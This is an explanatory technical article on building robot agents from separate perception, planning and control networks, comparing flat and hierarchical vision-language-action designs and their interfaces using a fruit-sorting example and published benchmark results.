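# Building one agent from separate perception, planning and control networks

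## Perception, planning and control networks in one agent

In machine learning, an agent is a system that receives observations of its surroundings and takes actions that change them. Many recent agents run on neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of values, called weights, that training adjusts through repeated small corrections. One network can do the whole job, or the builders can split the job among several connected networks.

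A common design uses three networks. A perception network turns raw sensor input, such as a camera image, into a description that the other networks can use. A planner chooses what the agent should achieve next. A controller turns that choice and the current sensor readings into actions.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a real robot had to put each fruit on the plate of matching colour. Suppose the table holds a banana, a lime and a red apple, with a yellow, a green and a red plate. From the camera image, the perception network produces something like "banana on the table, left of the yellow plate; gripper empty". The planner receives this description and the person's instruction, and outputs a subgoal, an intermediate target for the controller, such as "put the banana on the yellow plate". The controller receives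 the subgoal and the camera image, and outputs the motor commands that move the arm and close the gripper. The planner has to match the fruit to the plate because the instruction doesn't mention a banana, and the controller has to determine how far to open the gripper because the subgoal doesn't specify it.

The interface between two networks is the form in which one passes information to the other. Here it is an English sentence, but it could also be a path drawn on the image, a picture of the desired result or a movement command.

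### Policies and how networks learn them

An observation is what the agent receives at one moment. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists a robot's observations as camera images, the language instruction and the robot's sensing of its own body, such as joint angles. An observation doesn't capture the full state of the world. For example, a lime hidden behind an apple doesn't appear in the camera image. Some agents therefore also receive earlier frames, a remedy that the tutorial *Robot Learning* (2025) describes for reinforcement learning.

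A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of taking action $a$ when the observation is $o$. The controller is a policy in this sense, and so is the planner, except that it outputs subgoals.

Training a network requires a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's output is. The gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new data. When two networks are joined, builders can let the gradient pass back from one into the other or block it. If they let it pass, an error in a robot arm's movement can change the weights of the network that processes the image.

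Imitation learning takes its corrections from examples. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, and the recording (a demonstration) pairs each observation with the action the person chose. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, whose loss *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) gives in a form equivalent to

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid o)\right],$$

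where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the recorded pairs. If the network gave the person's action a probability of 0.5, that pair adds about 0.69 to the sum behind the average; at 0.9 it adds about 0.11. The loss contains no notion of success, only of resemblance. People are also inconsistent when they demonstrate, as *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) points out, and the network picks up the unwanted variation along with the skill. Nor are demonstrations cheap. In Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the bill for one Google dataset comes to 13 robots, three test kitchens and 17 months of human steering, for a little over 130,000 recorded tasks.

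Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a reward. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the fruit task, the reward might be 1 when the last fruit reaches its plate and 0 at every other step. Nobody has to demonstrate the movement, but the arm has to succeed by chance at least once before the reward carries any information. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps away also counts for less than a hundredth of its full value. Giving the controller a separate reward for each subgoal shortens the delay between an action and its reward, which is the idea behind feudal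 reinforcement learning.

### Models that turn images and words into movement

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It is a natural candidate for the planner because its training on web images and text teaches it facts such as which fruits are yellow. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM adapted to produce robot actions from images and an instruction.

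Two Google systems from 2023 show the difference. According to Lee, PaLM-E was a VLM that produced English commands such as "move the blue block to the left". It was too large for the robot's onboard computer, so it ran in the cloud, and a smaller model on the robot translated its commands into motor commands. PaLM-E was thus the planner and the smaller model was the controller. RT-2, the first VLA, came a few months later and had no smaller model. Google trained the large model to output a string of numbers that specified a target position for the gripper, an angle, and how far to open it. After the arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture and the model produced the next string. A single task could take dozens of rounds.

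RT-2 used this way is a flat agent, meaning that a single model receives the whole task and acts without a separate planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can also be the controller in a divided agent, where it receives "put the banana on the yellow plate" from the planner instead of the original instruction.

A policy that sends 50 commands a second and makes a new decision for each one has 20 milliseconds per decision (Stanford lecture slides, 2026). Most recent VLAs for handling objects instead predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced at once. At the same rate, a chunk of 25 actions lasts half a second, which leaves more time to compute the next chunk, but the arm carries out the chunk without any correction from the camera. Many VLAs generate the chunk by diffusion or flow matching, in which a network starts from random numbers and shifts them step by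 step, in directions learned from demonstrations, until they form a usable sequence of actions.

Kadam and Parsa sort the designs by how their parts connect. A monolithic model maps observations to actions in a single network. In a dual-system model, a slow VLM passes a latent vector to a fast action module. This vector is a list of numbers whose meaning the two parts learn together in training, and people cannot read it directly. In a hierarchical model, the upper network outputs something a person can read, such as a sentence or a path, and a separately trained controller carries it out. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, fit none of these types. They are general models that plan the task, then write and run control code in place of a controller network.

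### The control loop

Hu and colleagues found that one loop describes hierarchical agents, even though the agents look quite different. For the fruit task, the loop runs as follows.

1. The camera delivers an image of the table.
2. The perception network turns the image into a description, for instance a list of objects with their positions. Some systems skip this step and pass the image on as it is.
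3. The memory module adds the new description to the record of earlier ones and selects what the planner will receive: the last few steps, the whole attempt so far, or a summary.
4. The planner receives the contents of the memory and the person's instruction, and emits one subgoal.
5. The controller receives the current image and the subgoal, and outputs an action. The robot carries it out and the camera delivers a new image. This step repeats until the termination rule fires.
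6. The loop returns to step 1, unless the task is over.

Step 5 is itself a loop. The planner runs only once per pass through the outer loop because querying a large VLM is slow and takes a lot of compute, while the controller may run hundreds of times on the same subgoal. The controller works directly from the camera image, without the description from step 2. The agent therefore interprets the scene in two places, and nothing in the loop compares the two interpretations.

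The termination rule sets when control returns from the controller to the planner. The simplest rule is a timer, which returns control after a fixed period, such as eight seconds, whatever has happened. A success detector is another network, often a VLM, that determines from recent images whether the robot has completed the command. Hu and colleagues put explicit success criteria in the detector's prompt. For example, an object counts as "put in" only if it touches the container and no longer touches the gripper. The planner can also give each subgoal an expected duration, after which control returns.

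The rules handle failures differently. If the banana slips and lands beside the yellow plate, a timer still returns control to the planner on schedule. The next image shows the banana on the table, so the planner can repeat the command. A success detector would keep the controller working on the banana until it succeeded, which is better if the controller can recover but worse otherwise.

In this design, a few lines in the planner's prompt determine how large a step each subgoal covers. They instruct the planner to give a single command for immediate execution that the robot can finish within ten seconds, and to consider what the controller can do, judging by the history and the robot's current state.

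### The agent's policy as a formula

Seen from outside, the assembled agent is still one policy, since observations and an instruction go in and actions come out. With lighter notation than the original, the formula that Hu and colleagues give is

$$\pi(a \mid o_{\le t}, I) = \int \pi_C(a \mid o_t, l)\, \pi_P(l \mid m_t, I)\, dl$$

$$m_t = \mathrm{mem}\big(\phi(o_1), \ldots, \phi(o_t)\big)$$

The symbols stand for the following:

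- $a$ is an action, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $o_{\le t}$ is the series of all observations up to that step.
- $I$ is the person's instruction, "put each fruit on the plate of matching colour".
- $l$ is a subgoal, such as "put the banana on the yellow plate".
- $\pi_P(l \mid m_t, I)$ is the planner's policy, the probability that it emits $l$ given the memory and the instruction.
- $\pi_C(a \mid o_t, l)$ is the controller's policy, the probability of action $a$ given the current observation and the subgoal.
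- $\phi$ is the perception step, which turns an observation into a description, and $\mathrm{mem}$ is the memory module, which reduces the descriptions so far to $m_t$.

The integral averages the controller's policy over the planner's subgoals. For each possible subgoal, it multiplies the controller's probability for the action under that subgoal by the planner's probability of emitting the subgoal, and it adds up the products.

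Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner outputs the banana command with probability 0.8 and "put the lime on the green plate" with probability 0.2. The banana lies on the left. The controller moves the arm left with probability 0.9 under the banana command and 0.1 under the lime command. The agent as a whole then moves the arm left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. On any single run, the arm follows only one of the two commands.

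The person's instruction $I$ appears only in the planner's term, so if the planner leaves something out of $l$, the controller can get it only from the image.

### The options framework

The loop of perception, planning and control predates the models now used in it. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) looked for the minimal addition to reinforcement learning that would allow actions to last longer than one time step. In the standard theory, the agent picks one elementary action at every step, which suits muscle twitches better than a trip to a distant city. Their addition is the option, a course of action with three components: a policy that selects elementary actions while the option runs, a termination condition that gives the probability of the option ending in each state the agent reaches, and an initiation set of states in which the agent may start the option.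 In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, the option ends when the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states with a door present. An elementary action is an option that lasts one step.

Another policy, called the policy over options, selects an option and, when that option ends, selects another. Hu and colleagues took their control loop from this scheme, and the parts of the two correspond closely.

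| Options framework | Fruit-sorting robot |
| --- | --- |
| Policy over options | The planner |
| Policy of one option | The controller, given one subgoal |
| Termination condition | Timer, success detector or the planner's time estimate |
| Initiation set | No component of its own; the planner's prompt asks for commands the controller can carry out |

The gap in the last row is common. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), researchers often assume that an option can start anywhere. For the robot, this means no component rules out "put the lime on the green plate" when the lime has rolled off the table.

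In the basic version of the theory, an option's ending depends only on the current state, so the option cannot be set to stop after a set time. To allow timers, Sutton and colleagues extended the theory slightly to include options in which the choice of actions and the ending can depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

They also showed that any policy over options determines an ordinary policy over elementary actions, which they called the flat policy. The averaging formula applies the same idea to the robot, with one simplification. With the arm in the same position over the same table, the next movement depends on the current subgoal, which the planner may have emitted many steps ago from an older memory. The formula uses the memory at step $t$, so it is exact only at the steps where the planner has just run.

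If each option runs until it ends, the planner may need to make only a handful of decisions in a task of several hundred elementary steps, as Klissarov and colleagues note. The standard learning methods still apply to those decisions.

The largest change since 1999 is how a planner refers to an option. In the original framework, the agent picks an option from a fixed set. A VLA accepts any sentence, and a single set of weights has to produce the behaviour for every sentence. The planner can therefore send instructions that the controller was never trained to carry out.

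### Kinds of mismatch

The controller may be unable to interpret a subgoal because its wording or format differs from the training data, or it may interpret the subgoal correctly but be unable to achieve it, for example because a plate is beyond the arm's range. A network may also use outdated information, as when the planner works from an image taken before somebody moved the green plate. Two networks can contradict each other about the same scene. For example, the description may place the lime in the gripper while the controller moves as if the gripper were empty. A network's goal can also differ from the task. A controller rewarded whenever the banana and yellow plate touch may learn to push the plate against the banana.

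## Deciding whether to divide the agent

A builder who already has a VLA can give it the whole task. Adding a planner means running a second model, designing an interface and choosing a termination rule. Whether a planner is worth adding depends mainly on how long the tasks are and how well the VLA follows instructions.

### Reasons to divide

Separate networks can learn from separate data. As Hu and colleagues point out, builders train VLAs mostly on short recordings because these are easy to collect, and the resulting models have trouble with commands for longer tasks. A separate planner doesn't need recordings of arm movements, because web images and text already contain the facts it uses. Dividing the agent can also let builders use cheaper data. In HAMSTER, one of the systems that Kadam and Parsa review, the upper network predicts a path for the gripper across the image, and a separate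 controller follows it. People can label these paths easily, so the upper network can learn from data collected outside the robot's own setting.

A divided agent can also use an existing VLM as its planner without changing the VLM's weights, and the builder can replace that VLM when a better one comes out. Training a VLM to output actions often damages its ability to reason, which Hu and colleagues give as the other main reason flat VLAs do badly on long or indirectly worded tasks.

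The two networks can also run at different speeds, so a planner that takes seconds to make a decision doesn't have to delay the arm. The memory of earlier steps can also stay outside the fast loop.

If the planner sends commands to the controller as text, people can read them. When the lime wrongly ends up on the yellow plate, they can check the log to see whether the planner named the wrong plate or the controller carried out a correct command badly. A flat agent that outputs only actions leaves no such record.

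### Reasons to keep one model

The interface between the planner and the controller can lose information, because usually only the planner receives the person's instruction. If the person adds that the banana is overripe and needs a loose grip, but the planner outputs only "put the banana on the yellow plate", the controller grips the banana as firmly as usual. A flat agent receives the whole instruction, including the request for a loose grip.

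A flat agent may not make use of its text instructions. *Critic in the Loop* (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, as a flat agent and found that it tended to go for the nearest object, whatever the text specified. The paper also tested a version that generates a subtask before every action chunk. Across eight sets of ten trials, the extra step raised success in three sets (in one, from 0 to 6 out of ten), lowered it by one trial in three others, and made no difference in two.

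Dividing the agent also allows mismatches between its networks, which a flat agent avoids because it has only one. In an experiment in *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for a cooking robot and sometimes instructed the controller to add green onion when there was none. Controlled interventions in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) also revealed a misalignment between a controller and a planner that outputs target arm positions with a gripper setting and a duration. In the hierarchical designs that *VLA-OS* (2025) describes, no gradient passes between the two models, so the controller's errors in training do not correct the planner.

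### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the robot completes each one with probability $p$, regardless of what happened at the others. It completes the whole task with probability $p^n$. For ten steps at 95% each,

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Now suppose the agent notices every failed step and can try it once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing the task becomes

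$$\left[1 - (1-p)^2\right]^n = (1 - 0.0025)^{10} \approx 0.975.$$

Without retries, the controller would need to succeed at 99.75% of its steps to do as well. A planner that checks the table after each step can therefore help as much as a far more reliable controller.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, detectable and reversible, and real tasks often break these assumptions. If a plate is out of the arm's reach, the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. If the agent detects only 80% of failures, the calculated success rate drops from 97.5% to about 89%. Retrying also can't fix an irreversible failure, such as spilling oil.

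A flat agent can retry too, since it receives a new image before every action chunk. But most VLAs receive only the current image, which doesn't always show what steps are done. Lin and colleagues saw their flat agent repeatedly pick up beef in a hotpot task because it failed to track its current step.

In *RoboCerebra* (2025), Han, Qiu and colleagues built a set of simulated household tasks of realistic length, averaging 9.1 steps. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, succeeded at only 4.05% alone, even in the easiest setting, where nothing moved unexpectedly and everything relevant was visible. In the hardest setting, which requires memory and replanning, a simple planner with OpenVLA as its controller reached 11.48%, and a version that kept updating its plan and memory reached 13.21%. In the easiest setting, the version that kept updating scored 0.82 percentage points lower than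 the simple planner. Planning helped, but the divided agents still failed at most of these tasks.

### A comparison of flat and divided agents

Hu and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation on ALOHA, a two-armed table-top robot. They sorted their tasks into three categories. Short tasks require one placement, such as putting a banana into a bowl, and long tasks require two or three. Reasoning tasks refer to things indirectly, for example as "the item that monkey can eat". Each category has five tasks, and each task got 200 trials of up to two minutes.

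One study compared a flat agent with two divided ones, all with the same controller and instructions. The naively divided agent added a planner that used a timer and raw camera images, had no memory and did not reason before answering. The well-designed agent combined the settings that had done best in separate tests of each component. On a real ALOHA robot, each agent did the fruit-sorting task five times, with three fruits each time.

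| Agent | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Fruits placed by the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Naively divided | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Well designed | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The naive planner did not improve scores on short tasks, but it added 15 points on long ones, and careful design added another 26. On the real robot, the divided agents did much better than the flat one, but the difference between 9 and 12 fruits could easily be chance.

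The need for several placements explains only part of the flat agent's drop on long tasks. Four of the five long tasks need two placements and the other needs three. If the flat agent had managed each placement as often as it completed a short task, it would have completed about 46% of the long tasks instead of 25%. The rest of the drop probably comes from the long commands, which differ from those in its training. The naively divided agent had the same score on short tasks but came much closer to 46% on long ones. The well-designed agent beat its expected 59%, which is consistent with it noticing failures and repeating steps. These comparisons are rough because the long tasks involve some different objects and the short trials already left time for a second attempt.

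### Which design choices mattered

In the component tests, Hu and colleagues changed one part at a time and kept the others at a standard setting. The standard planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash with "thinking" switched on, so it drafted and checked its reasoning before answering. The controller was a Gemini Robotics model with 3 billion weights. A timer returned control to the planner every eight seconds. The planner received the image, a text description that included which objects were touching, and the last three steps.

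| Change to the standard agent | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner without thinking | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Smaller planner (Flash-Lite) | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Larger planner (Pro) | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Smaller controller (1 billion weights) | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| Smaller controller, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
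| Success detector instead of timer | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Planner's own time estimate instead of timer | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Image without description | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Image with plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Image with description based on object positions | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| Summary of earlier attempts added | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

The planner's size made little difference when thinking was enabled. Thinking mattered most for the small Flash-Lite model, which scored only 58.5% on reasoning tasks without it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the tasks require too little knowledge to show differences between the models, and that a larger planner may help with unfamiliar tasks, such as operating a new coffee machine.

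The controller's size and training both mattered. The worst result in the table came from a controller fine-tuned on demonstrations from the same simulator used in the test. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of steerability, which is how reliably a controller changes its behaviour when its instruction changes. After fine-tuning, a VLA often fails when an instruction is reworded slightly, and a planner rewords its commands all the time.

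A success detector was the best termination rule on long and reasoning tasks. The planner's own time estimates did worst on long tasks, probably because the time the controller takes varies between attempts. A timer works reasonably well if the period is right. Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds, because a longer period uses up the two minutes and a shorter one requires many more calls to the planner.

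The detector in this test could read the simulator's internal state, which no real detector can do, so Hu and colleagues corrupted its answers at random. Errors in 10% of the checks did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did great damage, because the planner moved on to the next command before the last one was finished. Missed successes did less harm, since the next check usually corrected them. A real detector may correct them less often, because if it misjudges a scene once, it will probably do so again at the next check, leaving the controller stuck on a finished command.

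Text descriptions helped only when they added information. With a VLM's description of the image, the planner did no better on short tasks than with the image alone, and it did worse on reasoning tasks. Descriptions based on bounding boxes (rectangles that mark where each object is) raised the long-task score by nine points but barely changed the reasoning score. The contact information gave the best results in all three categories, but it too came from the simulator. These gains may occur because VLMs tend to use the image less as a task gets harder, so a fact has more effect in words.

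The number of past steps the planner received had little effect. The agent completed between 57.8% and 59.9% of long tasks, whether the planner received one step, the whole attempt or something in between. Summaries of the current attempt didn't help much either. A summary of ten earlier attempts at the same task did help, because it gave the planner information about what the controller could do. The agent with a three-step memory scored 58.2% on long tasks in the memory test but 52.4% in the other tests, although the set-up appears to be identical. Differences of five or six points on long tasks, such as the gain from the success detector, are therefore somewhat uncertain.

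### The replication and the study's limits

Hu and colleagues repeated the main tests with different models and a different robot. They used planners from the Qwen3-VL family and π0.5 as the controller, and ran the tests on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Each of the three tasks asked for two objects by description, such as "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" and then the drink one pours over cereal. The flat agent succeeded in 43.3% of trials, the naively divided one in 70.0% and the best one in 83.8%. Planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights scored 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3%, so larger planners again did not perform consistently better.

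Fine-tuning π0.5 on a single instruction cut its success under the same planner from 73.3% to 32.0%, below the flat agent's score. The controller had overfitted to that instruction and responded less to others. Builders can limit such damage, but the result shows that a planner helps little if the controller doesn't follow its instructions.

The 67% on long tasks is optimistic. The best simulated agent used contact information that a camera doesn't supply. It also had a summary of ten earlier attempts at each task, while the flat agent had no comparable practice. Hu and colleagues chose the simulated agent's settings on the same tasks they used to report its score. The real robot used bounding boxes and an ordinary success detector, so its result of 12 out of 15 fruits is a better guide to what a builder can expect, though it comes from only five trials.

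All the scenes were static, and the study treated the planner's delay as unimportant. In a kitchen where people move things around, a slow planner would lose some of this advantage.

### Single models that reason before acting

A flat agent can also write out its reasoning before it acts. Kadam and Parsa report that training OpenVLA to write down plans, subtasks and object positions before each action raised its success rate by 28 percentage points without new robot data.

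Lin and colleagues built such a model on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. At each decision, it first outputs a marker that selects either reasoning or acting. When it reasons, it writes a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of what it has done and the next step. When it acts, it produces an action chunk based on its latest reasoning. On three long cooking and drink-mixing tasks, with 20 trials each, it succeeded 87% of the time. That was 30 percentage points above a flat π0 and 24 above a divided agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and π0 as the controller.

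The single model recovered from 8 of 10 errors, the flat agent from 8 of 14 and the divided agent from 7 of 12. In the ten-step example, the divided agent's recovery rate of 58% would give a success rate of about 81%, and the single model's 80% would give about 90%. These counts are small, but they indicate that recovery does not require a separate planner. Here the planner was often too slow. For example, it reported that the oil bottle had slipped only after the arm had reached the pouring position.

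The comparison isn't quite fair to the divided design. Lin and colleagues trained their single model on demonstrations with written reasoning for these tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such training. *InternVLA-M1* (2025) reports a similar result, where extra training on long tasks helped a unified model do better than GPT-5 as the planner. Both results show the value of training the planner for its tasks, which a builder can also do with a separate planner.

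In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains. They first fine-tuned π0.5 with two older kinds of intermediate text: subtask labels, and descriptions of plans and objects. The part of the network that produces actions attended mostly to the image and little to the text. This is likely because the text mostly repeated what could be inferred from the image and the instruction, so the network could imitate the demonstrations without using the text.

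Their recipe replaces this text with a trace that explains the next action. A trace covers what is true now, why that matters, what could happen next, what effect the robot should cause, which movement would cause it, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete. In one trace for "put the marker in the pot", the marker is standing upright beside the pot, the robot must grasp it before putting it in, and the gripper should approach without tipping it over.

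The training then runs in three stages.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro watches each recorded demonstration, describes what happens and picks out the important frames.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a trace for each of these frames. This produced 1.2 million labelled frames from about 75,000 existing demonstrations, with no new robot recordings.
3. The VLA learns to predict the demonstrated actions from the image, the instruction and the trace.

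For π0.5, the third stage also includes false traces. In about 5% of the examples, the trace contradicts the demonstration, for instance with an instruction not to grasp the marker, and the loss penalises the network if its action stays close to the demonstrated one. Without this penalty, π0.5 acted almost the same whatever the trace contained.

On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the recipe raised π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 45.3% with normal instructions and from 15.2% to 45.1% with vague ones, so vague wording barely lowered the final result. On a real robot, with 28 tasks and three attempts at each, the success rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%, according to the project page for *ARC*. The recipe also raised the success rate of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a model that predicts future camera images together with its actions, by 50 points to 61.0% on 50 tasks that require reasoning.

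In all these tests, a separate VLM, by default Qwen3.6-35B, wrote the traces while the robot worked, so the numbers don't show that a single model works better. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose this arrangement because the language parts inside the robot models were better at using traces than at writing them. ARC as tested is therefore a divided agent with an unusually detailed interface. It also avoids one of the usual drawbacks of division, because the controller receives the original instruction along with the trace.

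Training the controller to use the traces had a large effect, much larger than the small effect of swapping the external VLM. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the planner and the controller. But a controller that follows its text more closely also follows the mistakes in that text. If the VLM describes an uncertain grasp as secure, the robot may carry on with an empty gripper.

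Better controllers could in principle make it unnecessary to divide the agent. Hu and colleagues say that a perfect VLA would need no planner, since it could complete any task from the original instruction. They consider it more realistic to expect VLAs that are nearly perfect only on short commands, and they imitated one with a scripted controller that had access to the simulator's state. As part of the full agent, this controller completed about 95% of a set of hard long tasks. Removing parts such as the scene description or the memory could reduce success almost to zero. However, the script did nothing when it couldn't parse a command, while a learned controller would at least have attempted something. The size of the drop therefore partly reflects how strict the script was about wording.

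### Conditions that favour each choice

A flat agent is a sensible starting point for short tasks that name their objects. On these tasks, the naive planner did not improve results, and a carefully designed planner improved them by less than nine points.

For long tasks, a builder can measure the controller's success rate on single steps, $p$, and its success rate on the whole task of $n$ steps. If the whole-task rate is far below $p^n$, the controller probably has trouble with the long command itself, and a planner that splits the command should help. If the whole-task rate is close to $p^n$, the task fails because single steps fail, and a planner helps only if it can detect those failures and the robot can repeat the steps. Where a step can't be undone, as in pouring, it is better to work on the controller.

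Before adding a planner, the builder should also test the controller on reworded commands. The small controller fine-tuned in the simulator completed 7.5% of long tasks under a planner, while a larger controller without one completed 25.3%. A VLA that has learned only a few fixed instructions is better used without a planner until it can follow more varied commands.

A single reasoning model suits a builder who can retrain the VLA and has demonstrations with written reasoning for the intended tasks. It still produces text that people can read, but Lin and colleagues' robot paused for two to three seconds whenever it reasoned. A separate planner suits a builder who wants to use a VLM they cannot retrain or expect to replace often. If details of the instruction affect the movement itself, as with the overripe banana, the controller of a divided agent should receive the original instruction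 as well as the subgoal.

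## Choosing what the planner tells the controller

Interfaces differ in how much of the planner's plan reaches the controller. Suppose there are now two bananas in front of the robot and the left one is overripe. The planner plans for the robot to pick up the left banana with a loose grip and put it on the yellow plate. The table shows how much of this plan the controller receives through each of the five main interfaces.

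| Interface | Message to the controller | What it can lose | Can people read it? | What the controller learns from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | "Gently put the left banana on the yellow plate" | Exact positions, and any word the controller doesn't know | Yes | Recordings with a sentence for each short step |
| Tool call | `place(object="left banana", target="yellow plate")` | Anything without a parameter, here the loose grip | Yes | Depends on the function; a VLA behind it needs recordings with sentences |
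| Sentence with image region | The sentence, and a rectangle around the left banana | Details of the movement that the sentence leaves out | Yes | Recordings with sentences and rectangles |
| Picture of the desired scene | An image of the left banana on the yellow plate | The way to get there, including the loose grip | Yes, but not which details matter | Recordings alone, since a later frame can serve as the picture |
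| Latent vector | A long list of numbers | Hard to tell | No | Recordings, and training that ties the numbers to actions |

The loose grip also needs suitable training data. If the recordings contain only firm grips, the controller will squash the banana whatever the message.

### Sentences

A sentence can refer to almost any object or action, and a VLM can write one without extra training. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose planner sends the controller sentences for tasks such as clearing a table and making a sandwich. The planner is a small VLM with 3 billion weights, and the controller is π0, which was built from the same VLM. The planner receives the camera images and the person's request, and outputs a command such as "pick up one slice of bread". It runs again after one second, or immediately if the person interrupts with something like "that's not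 trash".

The training data keeps the planner's commands within what the controller has practised.

1. People steer the robot through whole tasks. The builders cut the recordings into short skills, mostly one to three seconds long, and label each with a sentence. The controller learns from these.
2. A large VLM receives the images and the label of one skill, and invents a request that could have led to it. For "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?"
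3. The planner learns to produce the label from the images and the invented request.

Shi and colleagues compared this planner with GPT-4o, a much larger VLM from 2024 that did not have this training, in 20 trials per task. They gave GPT-4o a list of the controller's most common skills to choose from. It still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle", and sometimes identified every object as a plate or a spoon. Hi Robot's instruction accuracy, the share of commands that fit both the request and the scene, was on average more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's. A current VLM would probably narrow that gap.

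When a human expert typed the commands instead of the planner, the controller carried them out almost without error. Short sentences were therefore precise enough for these tasks, and most of the remaining failures came from the planner's choice of command. Without the invented requests, the planner chose steps that suited the image but ignored the person's restrictions, such as adding pickles for somebody allergic to them.

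The planner in this design learns about the controller only from the training examples. It receives no signal about which commands the controller carries out well, a limitation Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Tool calls

A tool call is a message in a fixed format that names a function and fills in its parameters. The program that runs the robot then executes the function. Because the format is fixed, the program can check a call before the arm moves and, for example, reject one that names a plate missing from its list of objects. The planner can use the same format for tasks that involve no movement, such as checking a calendar.

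Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July 2026, combines tool calls with sentences. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the planner as a VLM, named Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks with the person, works out the steps, directs the controller and tracks progress until the task is done. The controller is a VLA that can move an entire humanoid robot, including a five-fingered hand.

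Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page lists text, images, video and audio as the planner's inputs. The planner outputs text, which can be a function call. It can work with any VLA and can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

A function that starts the VLA could take a sentence such as "put the banana on the yellow plate" as its parameter. The function call helps the program route and check the message, but it gives the controller no more detail than the sentence alone would. To control the grip, a builder has to add a parameter for it and a controller that responds to that parameter.

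Tool calls also give the planner a way to stop the robot. According to Parada, ER 2 can detect when a person comes too close and trigger a call that stops the robot safely. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls and requests human help when it is uncertain.

Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, but gives no success rates for the planner and controller together. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether this interface works better than plain sentences. A planner meant to work with any VLA may also send commands that a given VLA handles badly, whereas Hi Robot's planner learned the commands of one controller.

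### Sentences with a marked image region

A rectangle drawn on the camera image can single out the left banana even if the controller doesn't reliably distinguish left from right. *HiVLA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) designs both networks around this idea. Its planner, a fine-tuned VLM with 8 billion weights, outputs a subtask sentence, the type of action, the target object's name and the coordinates of a rectangle around the object. A program then crops the marked region from the full-resolution image.

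The controller processes the whole scene, then the enlarged region, then the sentence. Each part of the region also carries its position in the full image, because a close-up of one banana doesn't show which banana it is. In a task with three identical bells, removing the position information lowered success from 98% to 80%.

Every training step needs a rectangle, and drawing them all by hand would take a lot of work. In simulation, they can be generated automatically because the simulator has the location of every object. Yang and colleagues generated about 1,000 recordings for each of 15 tasks this way. For the real robot, they used two existing image models to label 360 human-steered recordings automatically.

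They tested several versions of the controller on nine simulated tasks.

| What the controller receives | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Region and text | 70.4% |
| Whole image and text | 70.6% |
| Whole image, region and the original instruction | 78.7% |
| Whole image, region and the subtask sentence | 83.3% |

The region and the whole image work much better together than either does alone. The subtask sentence added almost nine points on the five harder tasks but didn't help on the easy ones, since an easy task is already a single step.

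On a real robot, HiVLA placed a cup in 21 of 30 trials when only one cup was on the table, compared with 4 for H-RDT, a controller that uses only whole images. With three cups on the table, HiVLA succeeded 6 times and H-RDT never did. The region helps in clutter, but HiVLA still failed most of the three-cup trials.

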